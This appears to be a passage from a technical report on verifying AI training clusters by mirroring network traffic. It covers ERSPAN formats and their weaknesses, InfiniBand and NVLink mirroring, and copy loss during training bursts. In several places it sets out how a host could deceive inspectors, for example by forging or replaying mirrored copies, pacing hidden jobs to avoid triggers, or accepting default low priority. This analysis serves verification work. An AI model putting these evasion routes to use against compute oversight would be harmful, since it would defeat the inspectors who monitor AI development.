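The time before a Type III timestamp repeats depends on its unit, which the switch can choose. In units of 100 nanoseconds, a 32-bit timestamp repeats after about seven minutes, and some packets from a full link still share a timestamp because they arrive every 84 nanoseconds. In units of 100 microseconds, the coarsest that the draft permits, it repeats after about five days, but some 1,200 consecutive packets from a full link share the same timestamp. The extensions with 64-bit timestamps remove this trade-off, because a 64-bit count of nanoseconds takes more than 500 years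 to repeat.

These repeats do little harm while copies arrive steadily, because the collector can count them. But if the copies stop for half an hour and then resume, the sequence number alone cannot show whether the switch sent one billion copies in the meantime or 5.3 billion. Nor can it identify a single copy in storage, since a day of records from a full link contains each sequence number about 240 times. The collector should therefore attach its own date and longer count to every copy as it arrives.

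### How good a record the format makes

Foschiano and colleagues describe ERSPAN as a way to transport exact copies of packets. They wrote it for engineers who trust their own switches and want to find a fault, and the format provides few ways to verify that a copy is exact.

Types I and II do not keep the original Ethernet checksum, so the collector cannot use it to check whether the frame was intact when it reached the switch. The draft assumes that switches mirror only undamaged frames. The new checksum covers the wrapped packet, so it is correct even if the switch has shortened or altered the copy. Type III can preserve the original checksum and has a code for damaged frames, but a code of zero can mean either that the frame was good or that its condition is unknown.

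This loss matters less than it seems for AI traffic, because RoCE has its own checksum covering the data and the headers that don't change along the way. That checksum survives in any copy the switch has not shortened, so the collector can use it to detect accidental damage. Neither checksum protects against cheating, because calculating them requires no secret, and someone who changes the data can also calculate a matching checksum.

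Shortened copies are a more practical problem. Every network path has a maximum packet size. IP normally allows a router to split a packet that is too large, but ERSPAN forbids this so that the collector never has to reassemble the pieces. If a wrapped copy exceeds the limit set on the switch, the switch cuts off the end. With the usual Ethernet limit of 1,500 bytes on the path to the collector, a Type II copy of a full-sized RoCE packet would keep only about 1,410 of its 4,096 bytes of data. If the host had set the limit to exactly fit its RoCE packets, each full-sized packet's copy would lose its last 50 bytes, including 46 bytes of data, so every hash of that data would fail.

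Types II and III flag a shortened copy. Type I doesn't, but the collector can still detect the shortening from the original packet length in the copied IP header. A copy can also be lost entirely if a link further along the path has a lower size limit than the switch expects, because the router there isn't allowed to split the copy and has to discard it. The router would normally send an error message to the copy's source address, but NVIDIA allows that to be any IP address, even one missing from the switch's routing table, so the message may reach nobody.

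According to the draft, ERSPAN has no authentication or encryption of its own. Anyone who controls a router between the switch and the collector can read the copies, including a prover's gradients and perhaps its model weights. They can also change a copy, or remove one and renumber the rest. Any server that can reach the collector can forge copies by sending GRE packets with the switch's address as the source.

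Gigamon's *GigaSMART ERSPAN Tunnel Decapsulation* describes a device that unwraps copies and passes them to analysis tools. Before the device accepts a copy, the destination address and a flow number between 0 and 1,023 must match those set at the sending end. The administrator can enter 0 as the flow number to accept every flow. These checks keep sessions from getting mixed up, but they would not stop a forger, who could read both values from any genuine copy.

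Type III's timestamp has a similar weakness because it comes from a hardware clock that follows the switch's system clock, which the host sets. An inspector who compares the timestamps with arrival times at the collector would detect a clock that is wrong by seconds, but probably not one that is wrong by microseconds.

### What IPsec or a dedicated link would add

ERSPAN packets can travel inside IPsec, a standard method for encrypting and authenticating IP packets. The sender encrypts each copy and attaches a code that only someone with the secret key can calculate, and the receiver rejects anything without a valid code. The code also covers a number that IPsec gives each packet, so an outsider can't replay old copies or renumber the stream after removing some. This would deal with every attack by someone who controls only the path.

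IPsec's extra headers make each copy a few dozen bytes longer, which worsens the overflow at the analyzer port and requires more room under the path's packet size limit. IPsec's basic packet number is 32 bits long and must not repeat under the same key, so a full 400 Gb/s link would need either a new key every six minutes or the 64-bit version of the number. If the switch can't encrypt 400 Gb/s, a separate gateway has to, and the cable between them remains unprotected unless the inspector can see all of it.

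A dedicated link provides much of the same protection physically. If a single cable runs from the analyzer port to the collector, no router in between can alter the copies and no other server can send forgeries. The two parties can trace the cable by eye and seal its ends. They need no keys, and over a few meters the cable may be easier to trust than encryption equipment, which both parties would first have to inspect.

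But neither method shows that the switch made a true copy. Suppose the host runs a forbidden job through port 1 and has modified the switch's software to send the collector a recording of last week's permitted job. The switch wraps the old packets in headers with new sequence numbers and timestamps. IPsec then encrypts them correctly, or the sealed cable delivers them without error, and the collector would find nothing wrong with the headers. IPsec authenticates whoever has the key, which is the host if the key is in the switch. Both methods protect the copy only after it is made, so whether it matches what crossed the port depends on the switch's chip and firmware.

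IPsec also falls short if the verifier has to convince other states. It normally protects packets with a key that both ends share, so the collector could have produced any packet it claims to have received. If the record showed a violation, the prover could say that the verifier had forged it. Digital signatures avoid this because only the signer has the signing key. Signing 12 million packets per second is impractical, but a device that the prover accepts as its own could sign one hash for each second of traffic. The prover couldn't then disown the record, although the record could still be false.

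### Through the production fabric or beside it

ERSPAN copies can travel over the production fabric with the AI traffic or over a separate network. Sharing the fabric requires no new cables, but it has serious drawbacks for an inspector who wants complete copies.

The copies compete for bandwidth with the traffic they record. Every link on the way to the collector has to carry them, and one full 400 Gb/s port produces 405 Gb/s of Type II copies, more than a link of the same speed can carry. Parallel paths may not help, because a fabric usually chooses among them based on a packet's addresses and port numbers. The copies in a session all have the same outer addresses, and GRE has no port numbers, so the whole session follows one path unless the switches look deeper into the packet. Splitting the traffic among several sessions with different addresses would help, as far as the session limits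 allow.

An administrator can set the priority of the copies for each session. Foschiano and colleagues mention using high priority to get the copies through a congested network, or low priority if losing some doesn't matter. In an AI cluster, high priority would slow down the training job whenever its chips exchange data, so the host would have good reason to object. With low priority, the network would drop the copies at those same moments. OcNOS sets the priority field to 0 by default, which networks usually treat as best-effort traffic. A host could leave this default in place without arousing suspicion, and the inspector would still lose evidence.

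Copies that share the fabric can also be copied again. NVIDIA warns that sending copies out of the interface being monitored causes a recursive flood of traffic. A milder version can occur when every switch mirrors everything that arrives. The first switch sends a copy to the collector, the next switch on the path copies that copy, and the number of copies doubles at each further switch. The administrator could prevent this by excluding all GRE traffic from mirroring, but then the prover could hide a job's traffic by wrapping it in GRE. Excluding only packets addressed to the collector is safer, because those should reach the inspector anyway unless the host has diverted that address.

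A separate network avoids most of this. It gives the copies dedicated capacity of a known size, allows packets as large as the equipment supports, and leaves fewer of the prover's machines in a position to read or alter the copies. It requires at least one port on every monitored switch, plus cables and usually some extra switches to gather the copies. The management port, which already connects to a separate network in many data centers, is no substitute. Cumulus Linux doesn't allow it as a destination and requires a route to the collector through a front-panel port.

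Before a switch can send an IP packet to a neighbor, it needs the neighbor's hardware address, which it normally requests from the neighbor. Cumulus Linux doesn't send this request for ERSPAN, so if the address is not already in its table, an administrator has to obtain it first, for example by sending a test message to the collector. A prover might prefer a collector that only listens, because it can't send anything into the cluster, but such a collector would not answer the test message. The parties would have to enter its address by hand or put a device in front of it that answers on its behalf, an arrangement the draft allows.

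On Cisco's Nexus 9000 switches, the choice of port for the separate network also matters, because the chips are divided into sections called slices. According to Cisco's white paper on copying dropped packets, a wrapped copy leaves directly if the route to the collector starts in the same slice. Otherwise, it passes through the slice a second time over a 200 Gb/s internal port. If ordinary ERSPAN copies take the same path, a single full 400 Gb/s port would produce twice as much traffic as the internal port can carry. The inspector would therefore want an analyzer port in every slice that has monitored ports.

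If the collector is cabled directly to the switch, plain mirroring delivers the same copies without ERSPAN's extra bytes. ERSPAN is then useful only if the wrapper adds information, as Types II and III do, or if several switches share a collector that must know where each copy came from. An inspector could also use both the production fabric and a separate network. The fabric could probably carry truncated copies, since those from a full 400 Gb/s port take up about 3 percent of a link of that speed. The separate network would carry complete copies from the few ports where the inspector needs the data for hashes.

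## Mirroring on InfiniBand and NVLink switches

An administrator can have an Ethernet switch copy all the traffic that crosses a chosen port, within the session limits. NVIDIA's Quantum switches, which connect the chips of InfiniBand clusters, copy packets only when certain events occur, and the copies go to NVIDIA's own management software. An inspector who wants a complete record of an InfiniBand cluster's traffic has to get it from optical taps or from the servers.

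### Why ERSPAN does not carry over

*InfiniBand Network Monitoring* (Hintze, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes the InfiniBand packet. It starts with a local route header, which gives the short local addresses of the sender and receiver. If the packet is going to another subnet (a separately managed part of the network), a global route header with longer addresses follows. The base transport header, which RoCE also uses, comes next and contains the connection identifier and sequence number. The packet then carries up to 4,096 bytes of data, followed by two checksums. One covers only the fields that stay the same along the whole path, and each switch recalculates the other.

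ERSPAN's headers indicate that an Ethernet frame follows, so a decoder would misread the start of an InfiniBand packet as Ethernet hardware addresses. An InfiniBand switch also forwards packets by local address, and its data ports have no Ethernet link for sending ERSPAN packets. InfiniBand can carry IP packets as data, so a vendor could design an equivalent that puts each copy inside another InfiniBand packet. But a full-sized packet with its headers is longer than the 4,096 bytes that the outer packet can hold, so the switch would have to split the copy or cut off its end.

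Ethernet switches usually build their own forwarding tables, whereas on InfiniBand a central program called the subnet manager discovers the switches and adapters, assigns local addresses and loads a forwarding table into every switch. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes one such program, OpenSM, which runs on a machine attached to the network and occasionally checks for changes.

NVIDIA's *MLNX_OFED Software* lists tools that an inspector could use to map the whole network, print every switch's forwarding table, and compare the detected layout with a declared one. The inspector would need to save the address list along with any copied packets, because a local address identifies a machine only until the subnet manager changes it. But the host could move traffic away from a monitored switch by changing a single program's settings.

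The forwarding tables may not show the path a packet took. According to *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026), modern InfiniBand switches can use adaptive routing, in which each switch chooses among equivalent outgoing ports based on their current load. An inspector who monitors one of eight equivalent spine switches might therefore see only part of a transfer.

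Quantum switches can also do some of the adding in an all-reduce, a function NVIDIA calls SHARP. The switch then sends out sums that no server sent to it, so an inspector couldn't match those packets to the arriving ones by comparing hashes, even with copies of all the traffic.

### What Quantum switches can copy

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked how to copy the data arriving at one port of a 400 Gb/s Quantum-2 switch to another port (*How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*). NVIDIA's support staff replied that port mirroring on InfiniBand switches "is not possible", by design and under the InfiniBand specification. The reply is undated, and NVIDIA's newer documents show that it is too broad.

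NVIDIA offers an add-on called the Packet Level Monitoring Collector for UFM, its software for managing InfiniBand networks. NVIDIA last updated the documentation for version 1.19.33 on August 27, 2026. NVIDIA lists the add-on's five triggers for copying packets, along with their settings. An NVIDIA manual for UFM identifies the devices that make most of the copies.

| Trigger | Device that makes the copy | Settings |
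|---|---|---|
| pFRN, a notice about a failed route | Switch | On or off |
| Fast recovery of a failing link | Switch | On or off, with a threshold |
| Congestion | Switch | On or off, share of congested packets to copy, high and low queue thresholds |
| Errors on a physical link | Not specified | On or off, with a threshold |
| CQE, an adapter's record that an operation has ended | Server's adapter | On or off |

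The administrator can turn on each trigger for the whole network or for a list of devices. UFM stores the results as events, archives them in files and makes them available to other programs through its interface. NVIDIA's overview of the add-on gives no maximum number of sessions, copy length or copying rate, so an inspector could not tell from it whether the copies contain enough data for hashes.

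Three generations of switches support some form of this copying. According to firmware notes from NVIDIA (2023), Quantum-2 gained the ability to copy pFRN packets. Other notes say that Quantum-2 and the older, 200 Gb/s Quantum gained the ability to copy congested packets. The third generation, XDR, runs at 800 Gb/s. Version 1.19.33 of the add-on fixes a fault on XDR switches in which, according to NVIDIA, mirrored packets came from only one switch chip. A collector would have missed the copies from a switch's other chips, perhaps without any sign that they were missing.

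No public NVIDIA document appears to describe mirroring a whole port on any Quantum switch. Newer models run the NVOS operating system, and the monitoring chapters of NVIDIA's NVOS manual cover health checks, logs, link diagnostics, events and statistics, but not port mirroring.

The congestion trigger comes closest to what an inspector wants. When a packet arrives, the switch stores its data in a buffer at the incoming port and puts a pointer to the data in the outgoing port's queue. It then compares the amount of data that queue points to with a threshold, which the administrator can set from 1 to 1,023 percent of the incoming port's buffer. The threshold can exceed 100 percent because one outgoing queue can point to data in several incoming buffers.

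Even if an inspector asked for the lowest threshold and for copies of all congested packets, the switch would copy nothing from a link where packets leave as fast as they arrive. A prover could therefore run a hidden job slowly enough to keep the queues short, and the record would contain only the declared traffic. The copies also travel to the collector over the same network, so this setting would add traffic when the network is busiest. The trigger is useful for finding bottlenecks, but it can't show that a cluster ran only its declared jobs.

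### Capture on the server's adapter

Engineers who need to see InfiniBand packets usually capture them at the server. Ordinary capture programs miss RDMA traffic because they get packets from the server's operating system, which RDMA bypasses. NVIDIA's ibdump tool records traffic entering and leaving the InfiniBand ports of the company's ConnectX network adapters. The user starts ibdump, runs the application, and then stops the capture or lets it end when a memory buffer fills. The tool saves the packets in a file that Wireshark can open.

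NVIDIA offers a similar function for RoCE that makes bypassed traffic visible to tcpdump, another common capture program, but warns that the function can slow that traffic.

Unlike a switch mirror, capture at the adapter includes everything the server sends or receives through that adapter, whichever route the packets take. But it puts the evidence on the machine under inspection. The server's administrators start the capture program, choose its options and control the disk that holds the file, so they could stop the capture for an hour or edit the file before handing it over. A switch mirror at least sends its copies to a separate collector as it makes them.

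Another problem is that Cankaya's example block of 256 chips needs 256 captures if every chip has its own adapter, as is common. ibdump also doesn't support virtual functions, which let several virtual machines share an adapter as if each had its own. A cloud provider that rents out chips this way would need another method.

Hintze measured how many packets capture programs lose on a server. He ran five two-minute tests at each speed, sending ordinary TCP/IP traffic over a 100 Gb/s RoCE network. At 1 Gb/s, Wireshark lost 3.1 percent of the packets and tcpdump lost 7.4 percent. At 25 Gb/s, Wireshark lost 90 percent and tcpdump lost 70.8 percent.

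Moving the capture to a BlueField card, a network adapter with its own small processor, gave worse results. At only 1 Gb/s, the command-line version of Wireshark lost 65.7 percent of the packets and tcpdump lost 98.6 percent. For those tests, Hintze had to turn off a feature that lets the card's hardware forward packets without involving its processor. With the feature on, a capture on the card contained only the first TCP/IP packet and the RDMA operations. An operator has good reason to leave such a feature on for speed, so a record could be missing packets even if no one meant to hide them.

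A third program, ntopng, lost at most 2.6 percent at speeds up to 25 Gb/s. It used the card's flow records, which summarize how much data each machine sent to each of the others. The records could help an inspector measure traffic volumes, but they contain no payloads to hash.

The losses could differ with ibdump, which Hintze did not test, and with the large RDMA transfers of a training job. Even if a capture program lost nothing, traffic in one direction on a full 400 Gb/s link would fill a 64-gigabyte memory buffer in about 1.3 seconds. Adapter capture is therefore better suited to short spot checks than to continuous recording. Optical taps on the fiber links are the better option for recording an InfiniBand cluster continuously, although their equipment would have to read InfiniBand packets as well as Ethernet ones.

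### A slow collector in a credit-based network

InfiniBand uses credits to keep buffers from overflowing. The receiving end of each link reports its free buffer space to the sending end, which waits when there is none. According to a tutorial by Mellanox, the InfiniBand company that NVIDIA bought, each link has several virtual lanes, each with its own credits and receive buffer. A full buffer in one lane therefore need not stop traffic in another.

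The drawback is that when a switch can't send packets on, its buffers fill and it stops giving credits to the devices that send to it, so they have to wait too. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* describes how this can create "victim" flows, which slow down because of congestion elsewhere. To limit congestion, congested switches mark some packets, the receivers notify the senders, and the senders slow down.

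A switch can still discard a packet that waits too long at the head of a queue. In *XmtDiscards* (2008), a mailing-list thread, an engineer points to the OpenSM setting that controls this time limit. The limit is 4.096 microseconds times a power of two, so an exponent of 10 allows about 4.2 milliseconds and 18 allows about 1.1 seconds.

NVIDIA's overview of the monitoring add-on does not cover what happens when the collector falls behind, so the effect has to be inferred from these general rules. If a future Quantum switch mirrored a full 400 Gb/s port to a collector that could accept only 100 Gb/s, the collector would soon stop giving credits and copies would pile up in the switch. If the switch discarded the excess, the job would run normally and the inspector would lose three-quarters of the copies, much as on Ethernet.

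If the switch had to deliver every copy, it would slow the training job. A copy might be just a second pointer to data in the incoming port's buffer. If so, the switch could not free that space until both the original and the copy had left, and it would soon have no credits to give the sender. Live traffic on the port would fall to 100 Gb/s. Because the chips in an all-reduce wait for one another, a single slow collector could make the communication part of every training step take up to four times as long. A separate virtual lane for copies would protect other traffic on the way to the collector, but probably not the buffer where the original arrived.

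As on Ethernet, a host would presumably insist that the switch discard copies instead. The inspector would then lose evidence even on a network with a reputation for not losing packets.

### NVLink switches inside the rack

Traffic between chips in the same rack may never reach an InfiniBand or Ethernet switch. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 chips with copper NVLink cables with a total capacity of 130 terabytes per second. If each chip also has a 400 Gb/s network port, the NVLink capacity is about 18 times the combined capacity of the network ports.

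NVIDIA does not appear to have published a description of a port mirror for its NVLink switches. Passive optical taps don't work on copper, so a tap would have to reconstruct the electrical signal. The newest links send 224 gigabits per second over each lane, using four voltage levels to encode two bits at a time. According to Cankaya, the signal can lose up to 45 decibels along the way, which leaves about one thirty-thousandth of its power. Only a chip with elaborate signal processing can recover the bits.

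The NVLink switch already does this to forward the data. Cankaya's "tapswitch", a modified switch chip that copies sampled traffic to a monitoring interface, would use the bits at that point. Cankaya expects the added circuits to take up little space, about as much as the test circuits that chipmakers routinely include.

Sampling would keep the volume manageable. Cankaya considers sampling 0.01 percent of the traffic on links between blocks of servers. The same share of an NVL72's full NVLink capacity would be 13 gigabytes per second (about 104 Gb/s), which would fit on one ordinary network port. Such a small sample can still be useful because the prover can't predict which pieces the inspector will check against a rerun of the declared job. Cankaya suggests labeling each transfer between blocks with its job, layer and training step to identify which part of the job to rerun. NVLink traffic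 would probably need similar labels.

The prover would also want to know that the monitoring interface released only what the agreement allowed. If its output ran over optical fiber, the prover could put a passive splitter on that fiber and see every bit that left. Cankaya recommends this arrangement for network taps in general.

Only NVIDIA can build a tapswitch, because no outsider can add circuits to NVSwitch or give the monitoring interface access to its internal data. NVIDIA would have to change and test the design, and would probably also have to disclose enough of the NVLink format for an inspector to interpret the copies. This work probably accounts for much of the year or more that Cankaya expects before manufacturing. Racks already in use would still need new switches, because a firmware update could not add the circuits.

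Cankaya also considers putting the tap in a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends a signal partway along a copper link. Retimer makers, instead of NVIDIA, would then have to add an interface for the copied data. Current retimers of this kind add about 60 nanoseconds of delay per pass, and those for the newest links will probably add more. Cankaya's estimate of at least a year also applies to this approach.

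More of the computation is moving into single racks. A Blackwell NVL72 rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, and Cankaya gives about 150 terabytes for the planned NVL576. Cankaya thinks a single NVL576 rack could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. If so, a prover could complete the whole training run without sending any traffic between chips through a switch that an inspector can mirror today.

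The prover would still have to send instructions and data into the rack and get the results out. Cankaya therefore expects inspectors to rely more on the storage network and the data center's outside connections until someone can monitor the copper links. Storage traffic could reveal that the rack had loaded an undeclared model, but not extra use of a declared model already in the rack's memory.

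## Why copies are lost when AI chips exchange data

During training, an Ethernet switch that mirrors whole ports often gives an inspector an incomplete record, even when the average traffic fits through the analyzer port. The chips send much of their data in short, simultaneous bursts. During a burst, copies can reach the analyzer port several times faster than it can send them on, and the switch discards the excess.

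### How much each chip sends

Chips often combine gradients in an all-reduce by forming a ring, in which each chip sends only to the next one. Each of the N chips divides its gradients into N equal pieces and sends one piece to its neighbor. The neighbor adds its own gradients for that piece and sends the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has the finished total for one piece. The chips then pass the finished pieces around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them.

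Each chip therefore sends 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the data, for a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the data size. This multiple is 1 for two chips, 1.75 for eight, and almost 2 for thousands. The volume per chip hardly grows as the cluster gets larger, but the volume the switches carry grows with the number of chips.

Suppose 64 chips each have a 400 Gb/s port and 1 gigabyte of gradients, split into 64 pieces. Each piece is 15.6 megabytes and takes 0.31 milliseconds to send. The 126 rounds take about 39 milliseconds if nothing delays them, and each chip sends 1.97 gigabytes. The chips stay in step because none can send a sum before the previous chip has delivered its piece. For those 39 milliseconds, every link in the ring is full in both directions. A gigabyte is a realistic amount, since *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*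 (2026) puts the flows between chips that train on different data at up to gigabytes each.

Large training jobs often split an all-reduce into two operations, a reduce-scatter that adds up the pieces and an all-gather that distributes the totals. *NIXT* (2026) describes a tool that records such operations and reports its results for a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs. Reduce-scatter accounted for 58.5 percent of the bytes, all-gather for 41.2 percent, and complete all-reduces and broadcasts for less than 0.4 percent. About 70 percent of the bytes went through network adapters to the fabric, where a switch could copy them, and the rest stayed on NVLink.

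Training software can run the two halves of an all-reduce, the reduce-scatter and the all-gather, at different times in a step. In MIRI's experiments on bandwidth limits, the software spread the model's weights over all the chips. It ran all-gathers during the forward pass to collect the weights and reduce-scatters during the backward pass to combine the gradients. A step in such a job produces a series of shorter bursts instead of a single long one at the end.

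### Bursts hidden in averages

Operators usually record network load as an average over seconds or minutes, which makes the links look lightly used. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports measurements from early 2025 on a cluster of about 800 GPUs with 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports. Each port can carry 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The busiest port averaged 22.6 gigabytes per second over about a minute in a job on 64 servers, and 18.9 in a job on 32 servers. *SAKURAONE* cautions that these averages smooth out bursts shorter than a second and may understate the peaks.

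An average load of about 20 percent could come from steady, light traffic or from bursts that fill the link a fifth of the time. In a profile of two other jobs on the same cluster, the profiled chip spent 16 to 19 percent of each step communicating, which would be consistent with short bursts at high speed but doesn't prove them. Most of that communication time went to passing intermediate results between groups of chips that hold different layers of the model, and less than 5 percent of it went to all-reduce. The size of the bursts therefore depends on how the operator divides the model among the chips.

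MIRI's experiments had the same problem on a much smaller scale. Two servers trained a model over a 100 Gb/s link, which can carry 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction, and the recorded traffic stayed flat at 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. MIRI attributes the flatness to its monitor, which took a reading every 15 seconds, and says the true signal would be spikes near full speed, though it did not measure them.

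More frequent readings do show bursts, at least on NVLink. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that took ten readings per second on a university cluster with 319 GPUs in fall 2024. The multi-GPU jobs examined in the paper had highly periodic communication, including predictable bursts of NVLink traffic. Readings a tenth of a second apart are still too coarse to show when a burst of a few milliseconds begins and ends.

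*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, gives the shortest times, with a flow of a few to tens of megabytes finishing in roughly 100 microseconds on an 800 Gb/s port. It also describes coordinated bursts that arrive at switch ports simultaneously. A burst can last much longer than one of its flows. In the ring of 64 chips, each piece takes only 0.31 milliseconds, but the next follows at once, so the link stays full for 39 milliseconds.

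Real bursts are also less regular than this example. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic that peaks only while several flows overlap. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* found that the speed of large exchanges rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern on one older Ethernet switch but stayed stable on a newer model from the same series. Still, a constant rate is a fair approximation for long flows. The simulation paper assumed constant rates during steady periods, and its flow completion times were off by only 1 percent on average.

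### Calculating the loss

Let *R* be the rate at which copies arrive during a burst, *C* the speed of the analyzer port, *B* the buffer space available for copies, and *T* the length of the burst. If *R* is greater than *C*, the queue grows at the rate *R* − *C*, so the buffer is full after

*B* / (*R* − *C*).

If the burst ends sooner, the switch loses nothing. If it continues, the switch has to discard copies. A total of *RT* arrives during the burst. The port sends *CT* in that time and the buffer still holds *B* at the end, which the port can send afterward. The lost share is therefore

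1 − (*CT* + *B*) / (*RT*).

This assumes the buffer is empty when the burst begins, so the gap between bursts must be long enough for the port to clear its queue.

Suppose a mirroring session copies the packets arriving on eight 400 Gb/s ports to one analyzer port of the same speed. A single modern server can have eight such ports, as in the InfiniBand cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes. Suppose also that the switch can buffer up to 64 megabytes of copies, and that every 100 milliseconds all eight ports receive data at full speed for 10 milliseconds.

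Copies arrive at 3,200 Gb/s, or 400 gigabytes per second, and leave at 50 gigabytes per second, so the buffer fills in 0.18 milliseconds. By the end of the burst, 4 gigabytes of copies have arrived. The port has sent 500 megabytes and the buffer holds another 64 megabytes, so the switch has lost 86 percent of the copies.

The switch loses most of the copies even though their average rate is within the analyzer port's capacity. The ports are busy a tenth of the time, so they produce an average of 320 Gb/s of copies, and the analyzer port can carry 400 Gb/s. An inspector who planned the session from the host's monthly traffic graphs would expect it to work. The analyzer port's own counters would be even more misleading, because they would show an average load of about 45 Gb/s, or 11 percent of capacity. The port needs only 1.3 milliseconds after the burst to empty the buffer, and then it is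 idle for almost 89 milliseconds.

The 64 megabytes are an assumption, and the space available for copies could be much smaller. A switch's ports share most of its buffer, and one port can usually take only part of it. *Planck*, a 2014 study of mirroring by Rasley, Stephens and colleagues, describes Broadcom's Trident chip, which had 9 megabytes for 64 ports and let a single congested port use up to 4. The table compares the two buffer sizes for bursts of different lengths, with the same eight ports copied to one.

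| Length of burst | Copies arriving | Lost with a 64 MB buffer | Lost with a 4 MB buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 40 MB | None | 78% |
| 0.3 ms | 120 MB | 34% | 84% |
| 1 ms | 400 MB | 72% | 87% |
| 10 ms | 4 GB | 86% | 87% |
| 100 ms | 40 GB | 87% | 87% |

For bursts of 10 milliseconds or more, the buffer size makes almost no difference, and the loss approaches 1 − *C*/*R*, which is seven-eighths here. Preventing any loss in a 10-millisecond burst would take a 3.5-gigabyte buffer, about 55 times the assumed size. For bursts of 0.1 milliseconds, the inspector gets either everything or about a fifth, depending on the buffer. Getting everything also requires enough time between bursts, because each one leaves 35 megabytes in the queue, which the port needs 0.7 milliseconds to clear.

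Much of the loss occurs because the ports are busy at the same time. When all eight bursts coincide, a switch without a buffer loses 87.5 percent of the copies. If the eight ports were each busy a tenth of the time but at unrelated moments, as ports serving unrelated customers might be, two or more would be busy at once only 19 percent of the time, and the same switch would lose about 29 percent of the copies. Rules of thumb from ordinary data centers, where many independent users share the network, are therefore too optimistic for a training cluster.

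Each added analyzer port reduces the loss only by the amount of traffic it can carry. In the example, two analyzer ports lower the loss to 73 percent and four lower it to 48 percent. Eliminating it takes eight, one for each source port. Copying departing packets as well would double the rate of copies and raise the loss with one analyzer port to 93 percent, which is another reason to copy only arriving packets.

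The switch keeps every copy from the first 0.18 milliseconds of the burst and, on average, one in eight after that. These losses make the record unsuitable for hashing, because a hash of a message requires all its packets. If each copy has an independent one-in-eight chance of surviving, a message of only four packets arrives complete about once in 4,000 times. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X design makes the problem worse because it can divide an adapter's 800 Gb/s among four separate networks and also spreads packets over many paths within each one. The copies of one message may therefore come from several switches, and an overflow at any of them prevents a correct hash.

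An inspector could do better with the same equipment by mirroring one port at a time and changing ports at random. The analyzer port is then as fast as the source, so only the slight excess from ERSPAN's headers can make the queue grow. Over a long period the inspector gets 12.5 percent of the traffic, slightly less than the 14 percent that survives when the session covers all eight ports, but the messages are complete. An inspector who needs only headers could instead mirror all eight ports and truncate each copy to 64 bytes. The burst then produces about 64 Gb/s of copies, which one analyzer port can easily send.

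### Experiments with overloaded mirrors

The most careful published comparison of a mirror with a tap is Zhang and Moore's 2007 paper, *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring*. They connected two switches by a 1 Gb/s fiber link and tapped the fiber with a splitter. One of the switches also mirrored both directions of the link to another 1 Gb/s port. Two capture cards with synchronized clocks recorded the splitter's output and the mirror's output. Zhang and Moore then searched the mirror's record for each packet in the splitter's record and counted any they couldn't find as lost. They ran the tests with a Cisco switch doing the mirroring, then with an HP switch.

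A link carries traffic in both directions, so a 1 Gb/s link can produce up to 2 Gb/s of copies. With full-sized packets at about 60 to 70 percent of the analyzer port's speed, neither the Cisco switch nor the HP switch lost any copies. When the total rose to about 1.36 Gb/s, the Cisco switch lost 26.7 percent of the copies and the HP switch lost 27.0 percent. Both results are close to the formula's prediction of 26.5 percent. The buffer has little effect on that prediction because the test lasted five minutes.

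Zhang and Moore found no loss for the smallest packets at either load. A likely explanation is that the copies never exceeded the port's speed. The paper's plots of packet rates go up to 500,000 per second, and that many minimum-sized packets take up only about 336 megabits per second on the link. Zhang and Moore suggest instead that small packets don't easily fill the buffer, but this is less likely because no buffer can absorb five minutes of real overload.

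A third series replayed traffic recorded at a university department with about 100 users. This traffic was much more uneven, and at the higher load the switches lost 0.003 and 0.008 percent of the copies. Losses this small are more consistent with brief peaks above the port's speed than with a lasting overload. A mirror that passes an inspector's test with smooth traffic can therefore still lose copies when the traffic varies.

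Zhang and Moore also measured the order of the packets. With both directions copied, between 9 and 46 percent of the packets arrived out of order even when the switch lost none, as expected when two streams merge into one queue. Within a single direction, the share was usually below 0.01 percent, but on the Cisco switch it reached 29 percent in one test with small packets and 8 percent in one with the recorded traffic. An inspector should therefore restore the order from the sequence numbers in the original packets. Delays grew with load. On the Cisco switch, the average copy of a full-sized packet arrived about 2.4 milliseconds late at the higher load, which suggests a queue of about 300 kilobytes.

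These switches were hundreds of times slower than those in a current AI cluster. The formula depends on the ratio of the speeds, not the speeds themselves, so it should also predict long-run loss in current clusters. But the buffer now holds a shorter period of traffic. On the Trident chip, 4 megabytes held more than 3 milliseconds of traffic at 10 Gb/s. At 400 Gb/s, even the assumed 64 megabytes hold only 1.3 milliseconds.

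Rasley and colleagues overloaded mirrors on purpose. Their Planck system mirrors many or all of a switch's ports to one analyzer port and uses the copies that get through as a sample. They wanted to find congested links within milliseconds and reroute traffic around them, which does not require a complete record. They tested Planck on a 10 Gb/s switch from IBM and a 1 Gb/s switch from Pronto.

The samples were reasonably well mixed. With 13 flows competing at full speed, more than 96 percent of the time the collector received only one packet from a flow before receiving one from another, and neither switch persistently ignored particular flows. But Rasley and colleagues found no clear rule for how often the switch sampled each flow or port, so an inspector can't multiply the surviving copies by a known factor to get the total, as one can with sFlow. Planck instead uses TCP's sequence numbers,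 which count bytes. If two surviving packets of a flow have numbers that differ by a million, the flow sent a million bytes between them, however many copies the switch discarded. The resulting speed estimates were off by about 3 percent, even as the overload grew. RoCE numbers packets instead of bytes, and Rasley and colleagues expect the method to work with packet numbers too if the collector multiplies by the average packet size.

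So an overloaded mirror can still provide good evidence of how much data two machines exchanged, but poor evidence that nothing else crossed the switch. A short hidden flow during a burst might leave only a few copies or none, and without a known sampling rule an inspector can't calculate the chance of missing it.

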